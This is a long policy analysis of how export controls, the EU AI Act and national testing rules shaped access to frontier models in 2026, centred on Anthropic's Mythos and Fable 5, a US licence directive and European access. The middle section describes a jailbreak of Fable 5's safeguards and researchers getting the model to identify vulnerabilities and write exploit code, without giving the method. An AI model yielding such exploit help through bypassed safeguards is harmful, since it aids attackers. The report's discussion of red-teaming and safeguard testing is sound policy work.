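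ENISA could not start immediately because the two sides still had to agree on what Agence Europe called "secure access". Heise online reported that one open question was how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model. Some of the later delay may therefore have come from European caution.

In May George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised in cybersecurity. The plan also covered European governments and businesses and included briefings by OpenAI engineers. Schaefer wrote that OpenAI had already shared the model, while LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, described an offer still under discussion. EU law applied equally to OpenAI and its rival, so it does not explain why only OpenAI offered access. OpenAI had a commercial reason to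 do so while EU officials were annoyed with its rival.

### What Washington did before June

As far as is publicly known, the US government did not order Anthropic to leave Europe out in April. But at the end of that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed a plan to extend Mythos to 120 companies (The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026)).

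Accounts of the White House's reasons differ. Schaefer cites security concerns. The *Journal* cited a shortage of computing power, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint and said it was discussing additional recipients with the government.

This opposition did not block wider access for long, if at all. The number of organisations with access later passed 120, and Anthropic offered the model to ENISA a month after the report. Anthropic itself appears to have decided to exclude Europe in the first weeks. Pressure from Washington may have slowed any expansion after that, but nobody has published enough of the discussions to show by how much.

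### Did the AI Act give the Commission a right to Mythos?

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, suggested in May that the AI Act would solve the problem. He said the Commission would ensure it received access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, was more cautious at a European Parliament hearing on 6 May. According to LaCasse, she hoped Anthropic would honour the Code of Practice, which it had signed, if and when it released Mythos to the general public.

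A model can be placed on the market under the Act without a general release, and a single customer in the EU could be enough. If Anthropic let Amazon's engineers in Dublin use Mythos Preview, the Commission could argue that the model was on the EU market. Its case was much weaker if every recipient used the model only in the United States. Anthropic could also have claimed the exemption for testing before market placement, although its partners were already using the preview to secure real software.

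The Commission's position improved on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Since the Commission counts such versions as a single model, the AI Office could argue that Anthropic's European sales of Fable 5 also brought Mythos 5 under the Act, even if no European had been allowed to use it.

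The AI Office can demand access to a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act. But ENISA and European banks wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and the Act does not require a developer to give anyone access for that purpose.

### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company would need a licence before supplying either model abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

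The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, but not lawful permanent residents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes them. News reports often describe the order slightly too broadly, as a ban on all foreign nationals. For example, the ban applied to a Spanish engineer working in California on a temporary visa, but not to one with permanent residence.

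Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

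API access made the problem harder. When a company's software sends a request to a model, the developer may see only the company's account, not the employee who made the request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that internal tools and autonomous agents might be passing foreign employees' requests to the models automatically.

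Constantin reports that some early users of Mythos Preview, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept their access during the shutdown. This may be because Lutnick's letter named the two newer models. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which was using the newest version of Mythos, was affected by the order.

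### The reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* linked the order to a jailbreak posted on X two days earlier. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers instead, and PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the matter to White House officials.

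The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

If those results are right, the order denied foreign attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. The tests are not neutral evidence, because Anthropic ran them itself and wanted its products back on sale. But the comparison was specific enough for others to repeat, and Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found Fable 5's safeguards very strong.

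The government still had some reason to be cautious. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Officials had just learned of one way around the safeguards and could not know how many others existed. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That reduced the risk but could not rule it out.

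Anthropic complied but called the response disproportionate. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough to require a model's withdrawal, no developer could release new models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

Some observers suspected another motive. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic since the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the policy expert Dean Ball said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or was extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed the company's publicity, arguing that a firm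 that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical information that leave a country. The Commerce Department also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, or "deemed export". The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, it has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

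Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither fits a worldwide ban easily. The second, for example, is aimed at military intelligence users in particular countries, while a worldwide ban would also cut off civilians in countries such as Portugal.

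The treatment of remote access was even more unusual, because the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Someone who uses Fable 5 through a website receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

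The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, but Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument works. The regulations do not treat the release of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not be enough to make the release of a model's answers a deemed export.

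On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they were lawful. The Commerce Department could therefore impose similar controls again, and the next company would still not know whether they were lawful.

### The terms of the withdrawal

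The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when a second letter allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. About 100 organisations regained access. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) describes them as American. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption included foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. A French citizen working for an approved company in Virginia could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while ENISA's staff in Greece could not. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

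On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an entry in a database of trade measures, gives the same date. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. It had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

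*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter based the withdrawal of the licence requirement on Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

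Anthropic published its own commitments to give government evaluators early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards before a broad release, and provide staff and computing power for the work. These commitments resemble the testing rules in California or the EU, but they apply to only one company and come from a negotiation rather than a statute. European users' access now depends partly on whether Anthropic satisfies American testers, and the EU has no say in those tests.

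### European access by the end of 2026

In June, Constantin reported that the directive had cut off ENISA. The agency's terms of access were still under negotiation at the start of the month, so it had probably lost a promised place in Glasswing rather than a working account. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government on access for Glasswing's international partners.

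ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after the model's June release to selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). On 10 September Regnier confirmed that the agency was testing it and said ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which remained closed for the time being, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

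The directive explains only 18 days of that wait. Another ten weeks passed between its withdrawal and the Commission's announcement, when no licence requirement blocked access. The negotiations over secure access and Anthropic's coordination with Washington could each explain part of that later delay.

The AI Act's enforcement powers began on 2 August and may have given the Commission more leverage. But Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the model went to ENISA, which does not enforce the Act. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have announced wider access to Mythos for EU institutions by early December.

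### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI held back a model before launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, confirms that the US government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that the company told the government who they were. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement permanent because it would keep the best tools from developers, security teams and partners abroad.

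Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and was the first that the US government had made to an American AI company before a model's release. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer.

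The White House denied that it was licensing GPT-5.6. After CAISI tested the model and officials met OpenAI again, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had given the company its approval. An official responded that companies needed no such permission, citing President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out compulsory licensing and calls for a voluntary system of early government access.

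OpenAI probably had no legal duty to agree, but it knew what had just happened to Anthropic, which may have made even a voluntary request hard to refuse. The limited preview lasted 13 days, until the broad launch on 9 July reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The directive singled out foreigners, but no public version of the request did. US companies that were not approved partners waited as long as foreign ones.

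### China's draft export controls

China's government has also proposed export controls. Its draft of 16 October 2026 lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. This approach is almost the reverse of Lutnick's directive, which treated remote access itself as an export.

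A Chinese company might need a licence to install a restricted model in a Frankfurt data centre for German customers, but it would not need one to serve the same customers through an API on servers in Hangzhou. The draft would therefore make it easier to serve Europeans from China than from Europe, although European privacy regulators have objected to such transfers of personal data to China.

The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so Europeans who have downloaded Chinese weights could keep using them. Open-source exports that need approval would go through a simplified procedure. A developer might still need permission to publish the weights of a new restricted model, depending on how the final rules define the exemption.

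The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The controls were still a draft in early December, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### How an export control differs from a condition of entry

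Under an export control, the developer's home government decides whether a model may leave the country. If it refuses, neither the developer nor the foreign customer can get around the refusal by complying with the customer's own law. The EU's conditions of entry, by contrast, leave the developer to choose whether to meet them or stay out of the market.

If Canada ordered Tamarack, the hypothetical Montreal developer, to stop serving foreigners, the Brazilian company's tutoring app, which is built on Tamarack's model, would stop working in Lisbon. This would happen even if both companies had complied with every duty in the AI Act, and the Act would give the Commission no way to restore the app.

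Home governments can also enforce their orders much more easily than foreign governments can. Lutnick obtained a worldwide shutdown in an evening because Anthropic's headquarters, executives and much of its business are in the United States. Italy's data protection authority had no such leverage over DeepSeek. A home government largely loses this advantage once a developer has published a model's weights.

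The two kinds of rule can also conflict. AI Office staff who are EU citizens living in Brussels are foreign persons under American export law. If the Commission demanded access to a model while an order like the June directive was in force, the developer would need a US licence to give these staff access. Without one, it would risk an EU fine if it refused and American criminal penalties if it granted access. This did not happen in 2026 because the directive ended a month before the Commission's powers began.

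### Europe's dependence on American decisions

Members of the European Parliament had complained about dependence before the directive. In May, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin told Schaefer that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models Europeans could see. Sandro Gozi, from the same political group, objected to relying on private companies as well as foreign governments. The directive supported Yon-Courtin's argument more directly, since it took away a product that Anthropic wanted to sell. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that such models help defenders only if access is reliable and uninterrupted.

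A European substitute would reduce this risk, but Schaefer notes that developers such as France's Mistral are far behind American ones in models and capital. European businesses could also keep a second supplier. That would have worked during the June shutdown, because OpenAI's models and Anthropic's older ones remained available, but it would not help against an order covering every American developer.

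Speakers at the 6 May hearing had been less alarmed about going without Mythos. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already using less advanced models to find and fix their vulnerabilities. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, wanted governments to finish the basic work as well. According to LaCasse, only 21 of the 27 member states had put the EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, into national law.

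## Do different national rules divide the global supply of models?

The June 2026 directive ordered Anthropic to separate its customers by nationality. Testing rules, by contrast, let developers decide whether to treat countries differently. One prediction, which scholars call the Brussels effect, is that developers will follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, because one standard costs less than several. The opposing prediction is that they will leave countries with costly rules, release models there later, or offer reduced versions, so that people in different countries end up with different models.

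### The Brussels effect

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the American law professor Anu Bradford coined the term and argued that EU rules spread through the market, without treaties or the cooperation of other governments.

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out the conditions for a regulator's rules to spread abroad. The regulator needs a large domestic market, the capacity to make and enforce rules, and a willingness to make them strict. It must regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than capital, which can. The company's production must also be "non-divisible", meaning that it would be legally or technically impossible, or too expensive, to follow different standards in different markets.

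Bradford thinks non-divisibility explains the most, because it accounts for why companies follow one rule worldwide in some cases and exploit laxer rules in others. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) gives examples. Two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. A service built around EU privacy rules from the start may be hard to rebuild for other markets. Even when a company could make two versions, it may save more by making one in large volumes.

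Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the first draft of the AI Act. They split the company's choice into two decisions. It first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the EU version elsewhere or make a separate one. It will sell the EU version everywhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

Here R₁ is the revenue the EU version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of following EU rules there. R₂ and V₂ are the revenue and running compliance costs of a separate version. F is the fixed cost of making that version comply with other countries' laws, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of EU compliance is on neither side because a company that stays in the EU has to pay it either way.

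Siegmann and Anderljung expected the Act to change some products worldwide, especially medical devices and perhaps the large models that other companies build on. They estimated the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more. But they also thought that if compliance was expensive, developers might launch in other markets first and bring their products to the EU later or never.

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution expected the EU AI Act to have only a limited Brussels effect. He thought a platform such as LinkedIn might use one recommendation algorithm everywhere, because splitting it would be costly. But a company that already sells different versions in different regions has less reason to unify them. This objection matters for AI developers, which can easily vary a product by country even when the model behind it is the same.

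### Test once, release country by country

To test for dangerous capabilities, a developer might have biologists ask the model for help with a pathogen, or let it attack a copy of a company's network. If people in Lyon and Albany use the same model, one test covers both. Selling the tested model in Brazil adds almost nothing to the cost of the test, so V₁ is close to zero. The test does not make the product worse for Brazilian customers, so R₁ is no lower than R₂. The developer therefore has no reason to make an untested version for Brazil.

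The developer can still decide country by country where to release the model and which features to include. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the location checks this requires to be cheap. They noted that Tesla once used a software update to limit its driver-assistance features in Europe while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Testing duties should therefore push developers towards similar tests everywhere, while rules about features or data should more often lead them to withhold something from a region. Interoperability rules are the clearest example of the second effect. A company that opens its phone software to rival assistants loses an advantage over them, so R₁ falls. It can also keep the software closed elsewhere at little cost. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that much of the Digital Markets Act would not spread abroad for roughly this reason. Apple's decision to withhold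 Siri AI from European iPhones fits their prediction.

The effect of rules on training data is harder to predict. A developer cannot remove a European's photographs from a finished model by changing a setting, and may have to train another model. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", because the two versions separate early in development. Since training two versions would be expensive, Bradford's theory implies that the developer would train one EU-compliant model for the whole world. But the developer could also withhold the model from the EU, as Meta did with its multimodal Llama models. Bradford thought companies could rarely afford to leave the EU, but a company that gives its model away can afford to withhold it there.

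Content rules can make it impossible to sell the same version of a model in every country. A chatbot that answers political questions as the Chinese authorities require would be hard to sell in the United States, and Bradford notes that technology companies do not apply China's stricter online speech rules worldwide. Much of China's safety standard consists of tests for content that such rules restrict, so Chinese testing rules are unlikely to converge with Western ones.

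Even if countries share a test, a model may not be released in all of them, because two regulators could disagree about whether the same result shows an acceptable risk. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have little room to settle such a disagreement by withholding the model from Europe, because they have agreed to stop developing a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

If developers do run similar tests for every market, the EU may not be the cause. According to CSIS, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, over a year before the AI Act's duties for models began. CSIS says companies and governments influenced each other. The AI Act may have made testing more thorough, but the main developers would probably test their models without it.

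### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Tamarack, the hypothetical Montreal developer, makes a profit of €400 million a year from its flagship model in the EU, before the cost of complying with EU rules. Full compliance costs €30 million a year, but Tamarack already spends €22 million of that on tests and security it would need anyway, so the extra cost is €8 million.

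Tamarack also has to consider possible fines under the AI Act. Its worldwide sales are €5 billion, so the largest fine would be 3% of that, or €150 million. If it estimates the chance of such a fine at 2% a year, its expected liability is €3 million a year.

The minor feature, which recognises people in a user's photographs, would earn €2 million a year in the EU. To satisfy privacy law, Tamarack would have to spend €3 million in the first year on consent screens and separate storage that it doesn't need elsewhere. It also estimates a 1% chance of a €100 million privacy fine, which adds €1 million to the expected cost.

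| First year, € million (invented) | Flagship model | Photo feature |
|---|---|---|
| EU profit before these costs | 400 | 2 |
| Extra cost of compliance | 8 | 3 |
| Expected liability | 3 | 1 |
| Result if released at once | +389 | −2 |

Tamarack releases the flagship and withholds the feature. The tests it already runs do not affect either decision, but they could change the decision for a company with a smaller European business. If the flagship earned only €20 million in the EU, releasing it there would bring in €9 million after all costs. If Tamarack did not already run those tests, it would lose €13 million on the release.

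Tamarack may do better to delay the feature than to withhold it permanently. Suppose that privacy regulators publish guidance after six months, and Tamarack finds that it can comply for €0.5 million. The guidance also reduces the yearly chance of a fine to 0.2%. In the remaining half-year, the feature earns €1 million and the expected liability is €0.1 million, so Tamarack gains €0.4 million by waiting. It would lose €2 million by releasing the feature at once and gain nothing by never releasing it.

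Delaying the flagship is much more expensive. A four-week delay would lose about €31 million in profit, so it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of the maximum fine by more than 20 percentage points. Such a developer would rather finish its paperwork before the launch, or postpone the launch everywhere. This may help explain why the most capable model of its time has reached the EU late only once.

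The calculation leaves out reputation and the possibility that the Commission restricts a model's access to the market, which could cost Tamarack the whole €400 million. It also assumes a fine is a real threat. A laboratory with no European sales or property may find it cheapest to publish its weights everywhere and ignore the testing duties.

### Who signed the Code of Practice?

Signing the Code limits a developer's freedom somewhat but should reduce its legal risk. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice* (Reuters, 2025) notes that companies that decline to sign do not get the legal certainty signatories have. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. That would lower the expected liability in Tamarack's calculation. Bertuzzi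 also reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Many of the others are small, and the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

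Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Its choice is consistent with testing duties being easier to accept than rules on data, but xAI is only one company and may have had its own reasons to avoid the copyright chapter.

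Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, who wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also pointed to a petition by 40 large businesses. Meta has not left the EU as a result, so a refusal to sign is poor evidence that a company will withhold its models.

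Meta has since accepted a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, 2026). That code had more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Adding a label costs relatively little and does not require a developer to retrain its model, which may be why many more companies were willing to sign.

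None of the main Chinese laboratories has signed either code. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, names the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese company to sign the labelling code. According to the commentary, signing might help the laboratories win European customers but could conflict with Chinese restrictions on sending frontier model weights abroad, while not signing would raise their compliance costs and leave them with no say in how the rules develop. Those restrictions were still uncertain when the commentary appeared, two months before China published its draft export controls.

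Chinese laboratories have generally not withheld their models from Europe, despite refusing both codes. Tencent's licences are an exception, but DeepSeek's and Alibaba's weights remain available there.

### One safety framework for several laws

A developer could use most of the same safety framework to comply with the EU's Code and California's SB 53, as one would expect if testing duties are converging. Both share the core duties that CSIS found in every framework it compared, and both also require incident reports.

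A framework written for the EU would cover most of what California requires, but a framework written for California would leave more of the EU's requirements unmet. CSIS notes that the EU also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include. A developer could write one document for both places and add a chapter for the EU, but it would still have to send separate reports to each government, with different deadlines.

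It is harder to establish whether companies use one document to comply with both the EU's Code and California's SB 53. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. This suggests that the company adapted an existing programme for the EU instead of creating a separate one, but it does not prove that OpenAI uses the same document for SB 53. A company might also run one set of tests and have its lawyers write two frameworks, since a promise in a published framework can create legal duties. Shared tests matter more than shared documents for the supply of models, because testing costs more than writing the documents.

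### Chinese open-weight models in the US and Europe

Western companies have adopted Chinese models even though their developers have stayed out of the EU's codes. Huxiu cites a *Financial Times* report that a growing number of companies in Silicon Valley and Europe use DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or GLM-5.2 for some of their work. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into the software it sells to manufacturers for managing their products. The US House Homeland Security Committee's joint report of November 2026 named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models.

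Cost is one reason companies switch to DeepSeek's models. According to Huxiu, the company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4, and the Estonian firm Floxy saved about 92% with an older DeepSeek model. These savings are probably larger than usual, since companies that saved little have less reason to talk about it.

The June directive gave Europeans another reason to consider open models, because nobody else can switch off a model that a company runs on its own computers. The economist Alicia García Herrero, quoted by Huxiu, wrote in August that Chinese open models had never been more attractive to Europe, partly because American supply looked unreliable. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned President Trump and the heads of AI companies that being able to switch models off overnight would hurt the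 companies themselves.

None of this shows what share of Western AI use relies on Chinese models. A company may use one for a single low-cost task and buy everything else from OpenAI, and many companies may not know whether the software they buy uses Chinese models. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry about companies using Chinese AI unknowingly, including through open-source software that depends on it.

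In October 2026 the US government barred federal civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products and services, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* reported (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and promised to respond to any substantive harm. The House committee's joint report recommended going further by keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It also recommended that the United States develop more open models of its own, which would give companies an alternative.

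The US government has been more cautious about acting against the laboratories themselves. A panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. A listing mainly restricts what American companies may sell to a firm, so it would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology. It would not by itself stop an American company from running a DeepSeek model it had already downloaded.

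If Congress or the administration adopts the committee's proposals, defence contractors would be barred from using Chinese models that other private companies in the United States could still use. The restriction would be based on national security, and a Chinese developer could not remove it by passing American safety tests.

### What users could get in late 2026

The table compares a few products in early December 2026. It covers only access that the companies or their licences allow, not access through VPNs or copied files.

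| Product | United States | EU | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | Available | Available | Not offered |
| Siri AI on iPhones | Available | Withheld | Not offered; simpler features with Qwen due in December |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected organisations | Selected organisations, including ENISA | Not offered |
| DeepSeek's open weights | Available, except to federal civilian agencies | Available | Available |
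| Tencent's Hunyuan 3D 2.1 | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

The largest division is between mainland China and the West. An office worker in Madrid can use almost the same general chatbots as one in Boston, with differences in features, licences and models offered only to selected organisations. Someone in Shanghai can use far fewer Western products but has a wide choice of Chinese ones. Chinese models with open weights partly reduce this division, because people in the West can use them too.

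Tests for dangerous capabilities are not the main reason ChatGPT is unavailable in Shanghai or Siri AI is unavailable in Madrid. Mythos is a partial exception, because Anthropic limited access to it over its hacking abilities, but no testing law required this. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

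### Should regulators accept each other's tests?

Under mutual recognition, each regulator accepts tests done under the other's rules. A country can also accept another's tests without requiring the same in return. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that countries that trade heavily with the EU have reason to admit products with its CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, without inspecting them again. Frontier models seem well suited to this kind of recognition, because the model is often identical in both places and specialists who can test it are scarce.

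Some testing already happens before any foreign regulator is involved. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements that let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluate their models before release. If the EU AI Office accepted CAISI's results on biological weapons, for example, the Office's small evaluation unit could spend its time testing for manipulation or testing models that CAISI has not.

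Recognition would save developers less than it first appears. According to CSIS, the AI Act does not require an outside evaluation, so a developer can already submit its own results to both the EU and California. Recognition would help more with a law like Illinois's, which requires an outside evaluator, if the state accepted evaluators approved elsewhere. It would also matter more to a developer with modest European sales than to Tamarack in the example, which would have released its flagship anyway.

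Mutual recognition of safety tests would not make most of the products Europeans lack available to them. Duplicated safety testing is not why Apple withholds Siri AI from Europeans, and an American evaluation would not resolve European questions about personal data.

A more serious objection is that governments test for different things. An American test for catastrophic risks may not cover violations of rights. China's tests overlap even less, and a European regulator could not use a chatbot's answers about socialist values as evidence that it is safe. Governments could recognize each other's results only for particular tests, such as those for hacking or biological weapons.

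Regulators would also have to trust each other's work. If one laboratory misses a danger and everyone else relies on its result, the model reaches every market with that danger undetected, even though a second team might have found it. Developers could choose the most lenient tester. Governments may refuse to share details of hacking or weapons tests because those details could help an attacker, but a regulator that sees only a summary cannot judge whether the test was any good.

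A good test result may also do little to determine how a government treats a model. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought well of Fable 5's safeguards, but their own department still issued the June directive. The EU would therefore have reason to hesitate before treating CAISI's findings as decisive.

Under a more modest arrangement, governments would share the evidence from tests, but each would decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable. CAISI could give the AI Office the tasks it set, the model's answers and the time testers spent, and the AI Office could rerun a sample of the tests. This would keep some of the savings and still give a second team a chance to catch mistakes.

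The political conditions for a formal agreement are poor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Virkkunen also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, which could start comparing test methods without waiting for a treaty.
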